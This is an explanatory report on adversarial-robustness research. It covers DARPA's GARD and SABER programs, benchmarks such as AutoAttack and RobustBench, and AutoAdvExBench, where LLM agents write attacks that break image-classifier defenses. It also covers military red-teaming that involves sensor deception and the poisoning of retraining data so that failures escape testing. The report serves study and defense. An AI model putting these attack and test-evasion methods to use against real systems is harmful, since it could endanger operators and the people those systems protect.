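Both studies also used a lenient standard. In a talk, Carlini (2019) pointed out that cryptographers expect an attack to succeed with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ and consider a cipher broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. He suggested that in machine learning, a good defense lets through half of all attacks, and people call it broken only when every attack succeeds.

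### Practice on defenses with known faults

Designers often misjudge their own defenses, so they need practice at attacking, and GARD's teams got some from Google's Self-Study exercises. DARPA called the practice defenses "test dummies" because each represents a common approach and was not meant to be the best available.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes 24 such defenses from the course, which Carlini and Alexey Kurakin wrote in 2020. The exercises are published defenses rewritten to be as short and clear as possible, so a student can concentrate on why a defense fails without first spending days getting old research code to run. The drawback is that the exercises leave out this tedious work, which is a large part of a real evaluation.

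### AutoAttack as a first screen

Many researchers use a ready-made suite called AutoAttack instead of designing their own attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four components:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which adjusts its own step size
- Auto-PGD aimed at chosen wrong classes, with a loss that does not change when a defense rescales its scores
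- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into a chosen wrong class
- Square Attack, which alters random square areas and uses the model's scores but no gradients

The settings are fixed, so a careless or hopeful designer cannot weaken the test by running ten steps instead of 250. The suite would catch several of the mistakes described above; Square Attack, for instance, would be unaffected by the altered truck classifier's false gradient. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers.

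A low score from AutoAttack shows that a defense fails, because the suite has found inputs that defeat it. A high score is much weaker evidence that a defense works. Tramèr and colleagues note that AutoAttack's creators had tested the suite on four of the same 13 defenses, and that it only partly broke two that Tramèr's team broke completely with its own attacks. AutoAttack also cannot be used directly on defenses that reject suspicious inputs, because its attacks are designed only to change the label.

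Better components would help, but for any fixed suite of attacks, someone can build a defense that stops them all and is still insecure. Designers who use the suite while developing a defense may do this by accident, by keeping whatever changes raise the score. AutoAttack is therefore useful for rejecting weak defenses quickly, but a defense that passes still needs to be tested with an attack written for it.

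### Agents that write the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but they had fixed tools like AutoAttack in mind. *AutoAdvExBench* tests a different kind of automation, in which an AI agent reads a defense's code and writes a new attack for it.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for image defenses with public code. They found 211 suitable papers, but after a few hours' work on each they could run the code from only 46. These gave them 51 real defenses, and they added the 24 Self-Study exercises. An agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. It succeeds if accuracy falls below half the accuracy on clean images, so a fall from 90% to 44% would count even though it is not a complete break.

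The researchers divided the work into four steps. The agent writes a function that runs the defended model, makes that function differentiable, tries an attack with a single gradient step, and then extends the attack to many steps. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Masked gradients caused much of the trouble. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient that added up the pixels. The code ran, but the gradient was useless for finding an attack. When a masked gradient made the many-step attack fail, the agent never found the right fix.

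Success rates had risen by the time Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* in July 2025. The table combines the results from both versions.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

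Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. Exercise scores are therefore a poor guide to an agent's ability on real code, and perhaps to a person's.

Some of the agents' successes may be partly due to memorization, because other researchers had already published attacks on several of the defenses. But when Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave agents the relevant attack paper, success rates barely improved.

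These figures are from mid-2025. AI models have since become much better at programming and research, so current rates are probably higher. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that designed new white-box attack algorithms for language models and outperformed more than 30 existing methods. For image defenses, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes, the best approach was usually for a person to write attack code and run it. Agents can now write some of that code.

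In the March 2025 tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model, so an evaluator could afford to try an agent on every submission before asking an expert to look at it. A successful attack would be useful immediately, since anyone can check the altered images. The evaluator would learn much less from a failure. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mainly because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

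## Which defenses held up, and for how long

There are no official scores for the defenses that GARD funded, so the best record of how they performed is in the researchers' own papers and in later attacks. The funded work is easy to recognize because researchers usually thank GARD by name or cite the number of its 2019 call for proposals.

Intel and Georgia Tech released their entries as OSCAR. Intel Labs has published the source code, the trained weights and its tools for collecting data in the CARLA driving simulator. Its introduction to the code gives no scores and doesn't explain how the defenses work. Intel also doesn't accept outside changes to the code, so OSCAR is not the kind of community project that Draper hoped for.

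Segment and Complete (SAC), a defense against adversarial patches, has a much fuller public record. In *Segment and Complete* (2021), Liu, Levine and colleagues credit only GARD for funding. The same award supported *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021). GARD also paid for part of *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) and supported three of the researchers behind *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), a paper on classifiers that can decline to answer. Tramèr and colleagues cite a DARPA contract but do not name the program.

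### Finding and removing patches

Object detectors use an object's surroundings to recognize it, so a patch can mislead them about things elsewhere in the picture. SAC therefore finds the patch and blacks it out before the image reaches the detector.

To find the patch, SAC uses a segmenter, a small network that estimates whether each pixel belongs to a patch. Liu and colleagues trained it on 55,000 images with patches that fool the detector, and then on patches designed to fool the segmenter itself. An attacker may still make it miss some pixels, so another step fills in the gaps. It assumes that the patch is a square of one of a few known sizes, and covers every such square that nearly matches the marked pixels. The result is certain to cover the whole patch if

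(wrongly marked pixels) / (pixels in the patch) ≤ γ,

where γ is a tolerance that the designers choose. With γ = 0.1, the segmenter could get 1,000 pixels wrong and SAC would still cover all of a 100 × 100 patch. The guarantee is conditional, though, because nothing in it limits how many errors an attacker can cause.

Liu and colleagues tested SAC on everyday photographs (COCO) and satellite images (xView), using Armory's detector for xView. The table gives mAP for patches of 100 × 100 pixels. Without an attack, the undefended detector scores 0.490 on COCO and 0.272 on xView, and SAC does not lower either score.

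| Defense | COCO, oblivious attack | COCO, adaptive attack | xView, oblivious attack | xView, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| JPEG compression | 0.372 | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.083 |
| Adversarial training | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| SAC | 0.450 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.221 |

To attack SAC adaptively, the researchers had to approximate gradients through the step that turns the segmenter's probabilities into yes-or-no marks, and they used a method similar to BPDA. This was the strongest attack they found, but it lowered SAC's score by only 0.01. JPEG compression lost most of its benefit when the attacker took it into account.

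These figures give unofficial GARD scores. On COCO, SAC's DFOM is 0.296 / 0.346, or about 0.86, and its DIBD, with JPEG as the baseline, is 0.296 / 0.036, or about 8. SAC would have missed the Phase 3 DFOM target of 0.95 but easily passed the DIBD target of 3. Most of the benefit came from training the segmenter against attacks on itself, which raised mAP from 0.187 to 0.405. Filling in the shape added another 0.035.

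The evidence from printed patches is weaker. Liu and colleagues report that SAC cut the attack's success rate on 138 APRICOT photographs from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to 3. The patches also predate SAC, and the researchers had trained the segmenter on APRICOT's other photographs.

SAC's strong result against adaptive attackers lasted until 2025 at the latest. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 patch defenses in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* and found that an adaptive attack easily bypassed SAC.

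Their main test was not adaptive. They used 13 published attack methods to make 94 patches with white-box access to 11 detectors, but the attacks did not account for any defense. They call this a white-box setting for testing defenses, a confusion that Athalye and Carlini had complained about in 2018. A smaller, separate test used adaptive attacks. The table covers the nine defenses that offer no proof and shows average precision (AP) for finding people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The undefended average was 0.31.

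| Defense | Approach | Mean AP, 13 oblivious attacks | Lowest AP | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model | 0.77 | 0.56 | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
| PAD | Patch segmentation | 0.76 | 0.41 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Patch detection | 0.76 | 0.47 | Weakened |
| LGS | Smooths busy areas | 0.72 | 0.30 | Bypassed with smoother patches |
| Ad-YOLO | Patch detection | 0.63 | 0.27 | Weakened |
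| SAC | Patch segmentation | 0.61 | 0.21 | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Looks for high-entropy areas | 0.59 | 0.19 | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | Looks for over-activated features | 0.57 | 0.06 | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 0.56 | 0.12 | Less affected than NutNet |

The defenses rank very differently against ordinary patches than against adaptive attackers. Jedi and Zmask did poorly against ordinary patches, but adaptive attackers gained little against them. Zheng and colleagues explain that both detect patches by properties the patches need to work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. This is a good reason to expect such defenses to last.

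Their explanation for PAD is less reassuring. They say its large segmentation model makes it hard to optimize an adaptive attack through its gradients, and they credit DIFFender's resistance to the randomness in its diffusion model. Large models and randomness also hindered the first people to attack many of the defenses that Athalye's and Tramèr's teams later broke, so PAD and DIFFender may have held up only because nobody has yet written the right attack. PAD also takes about half a minute per image, and in tests with printed patches it sometimes mistook people for patches.

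SAC's low score in the main test probably comes partly from narrow training data. With SAC in place, the detector's AP was only 0.04 against one kind of patch, AdvCloak. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on more varied data that did not include AdvCloak, AP rose to 0.71. The original SAC also found almost none of the pixels in patches designed to look like natural pictures, such as a dog. But an attacker who hides from SAC this way has to accept a weaker attack, because these patches leave AP at about 0.73 even with no defense.

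### Cleaning the input

Input cleaning tries to remove the attacker's changes without first checking whether there are any. JPEG compression is a crude way to do this. DiffPure, a far more powerful method from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds random noise to mask the attacker's pattern, then rebuilds the image with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in many small steps.

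DiffPure's designers attacked it adaptively and reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with about 65% for other cleaning defenses. But computing a gradient through dozens of rebuilding steps takes a lot of memory, so they estimated it with the adjoint method. Later researchers judged this attack flawed.

DiffPure's designers tested it for gradient masking with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. DiffPure resisted this attack better than it resisted gradient attacks, so they concluded that it was insensitive to gradient masking. An attack without gradients can reveal masking if it does better than gradient attacks, but doing worse does not rule masking out, because both attacks may be weak.

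*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that ordinary PGD, combined with a better approximation of the cleaning process, was more effective than AutoAttack against this kind of defense. By November 2023, about 18 months after DiffPure appeared, *DiffAttack* (2023) had reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient with more steps and more random samples, and measured accuracy between 42% and 49%. The higher figure came with lower accuracy on clean images, 88% instead of 92%. These tests shortened the rebuilding process, so they differ somewhat from the original setup. The paper was also proposing a rival cleaning method, but its results are close to DiffAttack's.

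*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Kassis and colleagues that diffusion-based cleaning collapses when the attacker computes gradients correctly and properly samples the defense's randomness. It failed even when the defender cleaned each image several times and took a majority vote.

AI-Guardian, another defense from a leading security conference, also failed soon after it appeared. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), a researcher directed GPT-4 to write the attack, and AI-Guardian's designers acknowledged that the attack worked.

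### Detecting attacks and declining to answer

A detector flags inputs that look abnormal. The Odds Are Odd describes one that supposedly caught 71% of attacks, but it caught none once Tramèr and colleagues adapted their attack to it. A detector is itself a two-class classifier, so an attacker who has its weights can attack it with the same methods used against other classifiers.

Some classifiers decline to answer when an input looks suspicious. This is useful when a person can take over, but a refusal may be all an attacker wants. For example, someone who wants to delay a cargo scanner only needs to make it reject every image. A test can also overrate these classifiers if it counts every rejected attack as a success for the defense and ignores rejected clean images, because a classifier that rejects everything would then get a perfect score.

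Of the GARD-funded work, *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* is the closest to this family. No independent team appears to have published an adaptive attack on it, so there is little independent evidence of how well it holds up.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has the best record of any defense without a proof. The designer attacks each training example and then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error J on the attacked version:

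min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which the designer usually approximates with a few steps of PGD, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem. Training SAC's segmenter to resist attacks involved solving a problem of the same form.

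The limit on δ is the most important part of the formula, because the training never tests a change outside it. For the truck classifier, whose score is 3x₁ − 2x₂, the inner problem can be solved exactly. At the input (0.5, 0.6), the lowest score an attacker can reach is 0.3 − 5ε. If ε is 0.05, that score is 0.05, so the classifier still detects the truck, and training with that limit would produce no error at this input. If ε is 0.1, the score falls to −0.2 and the classifier misses the truck. An attacker can also keep to a different kind of limit, such as changing only x₁. Lowering x₁ by 0.11 gives a score of 3 × 0.39 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.03, so the classifier misses the truck again.

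Networks trained to resist attacks have the same weakness. *SparsePGD Poster* reports on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel. Its accuracy was 87.4% on clean images but 5.3% when the attacker could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels by any amount. Talluri describes a wider comparison by Dai and colleagues, who tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing.

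#### The public leaderboard

RobustBench's main table covers CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. It records accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy any known attack has achieved. The entries below are from an April 2026 copy.

| Model | Year | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | – | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
| The original adversarial training of Madry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
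| With extra unlabeled photographs | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 59.53% |
| With 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| With 300 million synthetic images (the leader) | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The leader with MeanSparse added | 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The second row is the best evidence that a defense can last. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for this kind of training in 2018, and after years of better attacks, the model on the leaderboard is still at 44%.

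Much of the later improvement came from more data and larger networks, though network design also helped. *Robust Principles* (2023), whose best model is fourth on the list, changed the architecture of one ImageNet network and raised its robust accuracy from 42.00% to 48.94%. Progress at the top has since slowed. The leading model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best result on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

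Defenses added to adversarially trained models have done badly. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside the network, appeared to add 1.6 points to the leader's score under AutoAttack. An attack with BPDA erased the gain and left the combination scoring slightly below the leader alone. The designers also added MeanSparse to the fourth-place model, whose score rose from 71.07% to an apparent 72.08% under AutoAttack but fell to 68.94% under the BPDA attack.

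Adversarial training can also mask gradients. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues found this in TRADES, a popular variant, under certain training settings. The method's good record therefore applies only to particular well-tested models, and a new model still needs its own adaptive test. The GARD-funded *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training* can't be compared with other defenses in RobustBench's main table because it has no entry there.

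#### The cost and the ceiling

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with undefended ones. On ImageNet, where every defended model could be matched with an undefended one of the same design, the defended models' accuracy on clean images was 8.5 percentage points lower on average. On CIFAR-10, the top-ranked defended model is wrong on 6.3% of clean images, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended model. An operator who chose the defended model would therefore get about 13 times as many errors on clean images in exchange for protection against one kind of attack. Only part of that gap comes from the undefended model's better design.

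Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, built the leading model and estimated how much further the method could go. They measured how robust accuracy grows with model size and with the amount and quality of data, and predicted that it will level off near 90%. People shown some of the attacked images also seemed to level off at about that accuracy, because a change of 8/255 per pixel is sometimes enough to make one of these tiny pictures look like something else. The original label is then wrong, so a perfect score would be meaningless.

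On GARD's scores, the leader has a DFOM of 0.7371 / 0.9478, or 0.78, when measured against RobustBench's undefended network. That is above DARPA's Phase 2 target for images but below its Phase 3 target of 0.95. With Madry's model as the baseline, which DARPA's call gave as an example, the leader's DIBD is 0.7371 / 0.4404, or about 1.7, which beats only the Phase 1 target. Even a model at the predicted ceiling of 90% would have a DFOM of about 0.95 and a DIBD of about 2, short of the DIBD of 3 that DARPA wanted. This is a rough comparison because DARPA planned to use harder images and its own choice of attacks, but it suggests that this method could not have met the final targets.

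### Certified defenses

With a certified defense, designers prove that no attack exists within a given budget instead of searching for one. In the truck classifier, if each measurement can move by at most 0.05, then x₁ is at least 0.45 and x₂ is at most 0.65, so the score is at least 3 × 0.45 − 2 × 0.65 = 0.05. No attack within that budget can hide the truck. For a deep network, software can compute such ranges layer by layer. The ranges usually grow wider than the values that can really occur, so the proof often fails even for safe inputs. Designers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow, which limits what the networks can learn.

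RobustBench's main table gives a provable accuracy for just one model, a small five-layer network from 2020. Its guarantee covers 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images. For each of these images x, the network gives the correct label to every image x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value i.

AutoAttack leaves the network with 32.64% accuracy, so the proof understates its accuracy under attack by at most 0.4 points. The network gives up a lot of ordinary accuracy for this guarantee. It is right on only 44.73% of clean images, less than the 73.71% that the leader of the table gets under every known attack.

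However, a new attack could lower the leader's score at any time, while the 32.24% is a guarantee that can fall only if the proof or the software that checked it is wrong. Talluri cites work by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established verification programs. The guarantee also covers only changes within its budget, about 3% of the brightness range, so it doesn't apply to a sticker, a slight rotation or a change of 9/255.

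Certified defenses against patches allow any change inside a patch but limit the number and size of patches. Zheng and colleagues tested two of them, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, against a single patch on one popular detector. Each reached an AP of about 0.69, compared with 0.32 for the undefended detector and 0.87 for PAD and NutNet. The patches were not designed to evade any of the defenses, so these scores do not show that PAD and NutNet are safer. The amount of computation ObjectSeeker needs also rises steeply, because it has to consider every place where a patch could be.

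### Removing poison

A poisoning filter removes training examples that a model represents differently from others of the same class, and the defender trains a new model on the rest. Poisoned examples tend to stand out because they often combine a trigger with the wrong label. An attacker who knows the method can try to make poisoned examples that the model represents like clean ones.

The order of moves favors the defender against data poisoning, because the attacker has to poison the training data before the defender filters it. An attacker who alters an image can study the finished defense first. To adapt to a defense, a poisoner has to predict it and test the attack against a copy.

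Adaptive tests of data filters appear to be rare, but a recent paper tests a method for repairing a poisoned model after training. *GARD* (2026), which seems to share only its name with DARPA's program, describes a repair for models that match pictures with text. The method probes the trained model with adversarial changes, compares the model's internal representations before and after each change, and uses the differences to guide the repair. Its designers tried two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker repeatedly applied the repair to a copy of the model during the attack and adjusted the backdoor to survive it. In the other, the attacker trained the model to hide the differences that guide the repair. They combined each with two existing backdoor attacks, and in all four cases the trigger worked less than 1% of the time after the repair.

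That is a better test than many designers give their defenses. But the method appeared only in November 2026, and DiffPure and SAC also passed their designers' adaptive tests. Outsiders took more than a year to show how inflated DiffPure's result was.

### What DARPA's officials claimed

Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) reported that DARPA's description of the new GARD program called the field "increasingly pessimistic" because defenses might prove much harder to develop than attacks. Draper later told the Open Source Initiative that no single defense would be perfect forever. In 2024, Turek said at an online event that GARD had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, according to DefenseScoop.

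Turek and Draper could both be right, because a "state-of-the-art" defense outperforms its rivals but isn't necessarily secure. Turek named no defense and gave no score, but SAC fits the description, since it easily beat every alternative in its designers' 2021 tests. It also fits Draper's warning, since Zheng and colleagues bypassed it the year after Turek spoke.

The RobustBench figures also show why Draper wanted an equivalent of an encryption key's length. A score of 73.71% applies to one set of small pictures, one kind of change and one budget, and does not measure the effort needed to find a better attack. A certified budget is closer to a key length because it defines exactly what an attacker cannot do. But cryptographers can lengthen a key with little effect on the user, while the certified network on RobustBench misclassifies more than half of its clean images.

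Draper hoped openness would help, as it had in cryptography. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that technology improves "if you are open to letting people take a run at things". Adversarial training is the best example. Researchers have attacked Madry's model for years without finding a major flaw, and others have raised the best score from 44% to 74% by building on his method. For most other defenses, public attacks mainly showed that the original scores were too high.

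## Field tests of military AI under SABER

In GARD's white-box tests, the attacker started with the model's weights and, in most scenarios, direct control over the input. An enemy in the field would start with neither, a problem DARPA took up in 2025 with Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The program pays researchers to develop attacks instead of defenses, and a red team playing the enemy tries those attacks on the kind of military system that GARD excluded.

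DARPA gave its reasons for SABER in *Future Program*, a notice it posted in January 2025. Researchers had usually tested attacks on AI in simulation, or in physical settings under "relatively pristine control". DARPA wrote that the security risks of battlefield AI were unknown because nobody had practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), added that most studies leave out how an attacker would obtain the weights or deliver the attack. A patch used outdoors also has to work despite glare, weather, changes in distance and angle, and the sensor's processing of the image. In the APRICOT tests, printed patches had already done worse than patches pasted into images digitally. DARPA therefore treated earlier results as an upper bound on how well attacks work and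 wanted to know how close a real attacker could get to it.

But those results are an upper bound only for attacks on a model's input. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer managing SABER, complained in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work was "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the systems that train and deliver the model. A field test could therefore reveal either less or more danger than the laboratory tests did.

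### The vehicle, the drone and the red team

The targets in SABER's exercises are systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, according to DARPA's *SABER* page. Existing government-funded projects lend the systems and act as the blue team, which runs the system under attack. Contractors develop attack techniques, and one contractor combines them into a single toolkit. A government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. DARPA hopes the Pentagon will copy this arrangement to create a permanent red team that keeps adding new techniques.

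The first exercise is against a vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain, probably one from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving program. When a bidder asked about the cameras and laser sensor "on RACER", DARPA answered without correcting the name. DARPA has since reported that RACER completed its eighth and final experiment, at Fort Irwin in California.

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for bidders, Bastian (2025) traced how an attack on this vehicle would spread. The attacker corrupts the sensor data, so the software misreads the terrain or builds a wrong map. The planning software then misjudges which ground is passable, and the vehicle slows down or goes off course. The blue team tries to raise the vehicle's average speed, and the red team to lower it.

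The second exercise is against a small helicopter-like drone on reconnaissance or strike missions. Developers are giving such drones more autonomy so that they can finish a mission after an enemy jams the operator's signal. In Bastian's example, the attacker uses electronic warfare to cut off the human operator, then deceives the drone's autonomous system with misleading sensor data.

In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said that nobody had fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm. DARPA calls such a sequence of attacks an AI kill chain. The rules let the red team break into computers to steal or alter a model's weights, but not take over the steering directly, because the damage has to come through the AI. In one of DARPA's examples, the attacker gets into the data store used for retraining and poisons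 the data. The retrained model then fails in one environment but still does well on test ranges, so the blue team's tests would miss the problem.

Each exercise lasts nine months, with events in months one, three, six and nine. The red team sets a baseline at the first event using only existing techniques, then uses newly developed ones at later events. DARPA told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that each event would last at least seven days.

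### Scoring the red team

GARD's metrics scored defenses. SABER's metric, AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE), scores the attackers:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each rescaled from 0 to 1. The three θs weight these quantities by importance and add up to 1. A faster, cheaper or more damaging attack makes the bottom of the fraction smaller and the score higher. DARPA wants the score to exceed the baseline by 10% at the second event, 20% at the third and 40% at the fourth.

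Suppose a vehicle averages 10 meters per second when nobody attacks it, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. The table shows four invented cases.

| Case | Speed (m/s) | P | T | C | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline attack | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| More damaging, same time and cost | 3.4 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| Same damage, quicker and cheaper | 8 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.75 |
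| No attack at all | 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The second and third cases both meet the 40% target, although the vehicle in the third is no slower than at the baseline, and doing nothing scores higher than either. Testers therefore need to set a minimum amount of damage for the score to be meaningful, and to report P, T and C separately. DARPA may intend to do this, since it described the metric as a way to find a range of workable trade-offs. It also said the weights may change between the two exercises, which would make scores for the vehicle and the drone impossible to compare.

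Bastian's slides also list the drone's mission success rate as the measure without an attack and its failure rate as the measure under attack. If testers divided one by the other, P would rise as attacks improved, and the red team's score would fall. The call for proposals avoids this problem by defining P with the same measure in both cases. The slides also describe 1/ARTE as a stand-in for operational risk, but 1/ARTE falls as attacks get cheaper and more damaging, even though the risk rises.

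SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with the new techniques can assess systems better than a team without them. DARPA plans to compare the red team's later scores with the team's own earlier baseline, so any improvement may come partly from months of practice against the same machine. DARPA could measure the effect of practice by testing a second team with only the old tools, but its plan does not include one.

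### What knowing the model is worth in the field

DARPA has given seemingly inconsistent accounts of what the red team will know. In the call for proposals, it wrote that it would hand over no credentials or model weights before an attack, so the red team could get white-box access only by stealing the weights. But DARPA later told bidders that it would experiment with white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, and would supply different amounts of information to study the effect. Most likely, the red team will have to break in for some tests and will receive information for others.

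DARPA does not define "hidden-box" in either document. It used the term when a bidder asked about "no box" access, so the term presumably refers to an attacker who cannot query the model. Such an attacker would be limited to transfer attacks or crude methods that require no knowledge of the model, such as jamming a sensor.

Comparing attacks at different levels of access could give the military an estimate of how much protection it gets from keeping a model secret, which GARD's tests could not. If the red team slows the vehicle that averages 10 meters per second to 4 with the model's weights and to 7 without them, half of the slowdown depends on having the weights, and guarding them is worth a good deal of money. If the speeds are 4 and 5, most of the slowdown happens without the weights, and the money would be better spent on making the vehicle harder to fool.

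The comparison is fair only if the attackers' knowledge is all that changes. Testers can best keep the weather, light and route similar across access levels by randomizing the order of the levels within each day. They also have to freeze the model, because SABER's exercises include a working system for retraining, and retraining the model between events would change the target.

The red team's memory is harder to control. People who have studied the weights will still know what they learned when the hidden-box runs begin. If the hidden-box runs come first, the team will have had more practice by the time it gets the weights. Separate teams would solve both problems, but DARPA wants "full sharing" within a single red team. At the least, newcomers who have not seen the model should run the hidden-box attacks.

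The teams would also need equal time, money and computing power, and the same way of delivering their attacks. If white-box attackers alter the model from inside the network while hidden-box attackers put up printed patches, the results will combine the effect of knowing the model with the effect of having network access. DARPA may also lend the red team a surrogate system. The more closely it resembles the target, the more hidden-box attackers can learn about the target by studying it.

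A vehicle set to drive cautiously might slow down for any large panel beside its path, even one without an adversarial pattern, so testers need runs with a meaningless pattern on the same panel. DARPA also plans to include a human supervisor's decisions in the result. The supervisor should not know which kind of run is under way, because someone who expects an attack may step in sooner.

Seven days may not be long enough for these tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the drone's success rate from 50% to 30%, testers need about 90 missions at each access level. With four levels, that is about 50 missions a day. The vehicle tests would probably need fewer runs, because average speed is a finer measure than success or failure. Bastian's slide on experimental design compares the vehicle and the drone on features such as sensors and freedom of movement, but gives no method for separating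 the effects of access from those of other factors.

Even in a well-controlled comparison, a failed attack would not prove the vehicle safe, because a better team with more than a week might still succeed.

### Contracts and the first exercise

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. The work is on techniques for attacking AI systems in order to assess them, although the headline describes defense. Lockheed Martin has a contract worth up to $4.7 million, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), which also records that DARPA received 51 bids. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three awards total up to about $12.6 million,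 not much more than the $10 million the Pentagon requested for GARD in fiscal 2024 alone.

DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the BAE and Lockheed contracts run from February 1, 2026 to January 31, 2028, as HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026) confirms for BAE. If the original 24-month schedule shifted by three months to match, the red team first attacked the vehicle in June 2026 and returned in August and November. The last vehicle event would then come in February 2027, and the drone exercise would run from March to November. DARPA does not appear to have published results from any event or confirmed these dates.

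### Open and closed testing

SABER's results may never become public. DARPA told bidders that SABER is not fundamental research, so the agency must approve every publication in advance. Anyone who attends an exercise needs a SECRET clearance or higher. By contrast, outsiders could rerun GARD's tests.

There is a good case for secrecy here. Publishing an attack on a research model embarrasses its designers, but the harm is greater with a military vehicle because an enemy would learn how to stop it, perhaps long before the army can retrain and replace the model. The military may also want to use the techniques itself. When a bidder asked about attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA said this was "certainly within scope". The owners of real military systems would also be less willing to lend them if their faults would become public.

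The argument for openness is that researchers have often misjudged their own tests. Outsiders could expose the inflated results for DiffPure and many other defenses because the papers and code were public. If SABER's testers made the same kind of mistake, a weak attack could make a vehicle look safer than it is, and few people would be able to notice. DARPA intends to pass SABER's products to other parts of the government, including the Pentagon's operational testing office and US Cyber Command, whose experts can check the work. But there are far fewer of these experts than outside researchers.

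Secrecy is easier to justify for the attacks than for the comparison of access levels. DARPA could publish how much damage the red team did at each level and how many runs it made, without naming the weaknesses it used. An enemy could still learn something from this, such as whether the weights are worth stealing. But it would also help anyone deciding how closely to guard a model, since almost all the published evidence on that question comes from laboratories.

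Anything DARPA releases will cover only part of military AI. SABER is limited to discriminative models, which interpret data such as camera images, because DARPA expects these to be widespread in near-term military systems. It excludes generative models, including language models. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming language models but was not looking at older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems.

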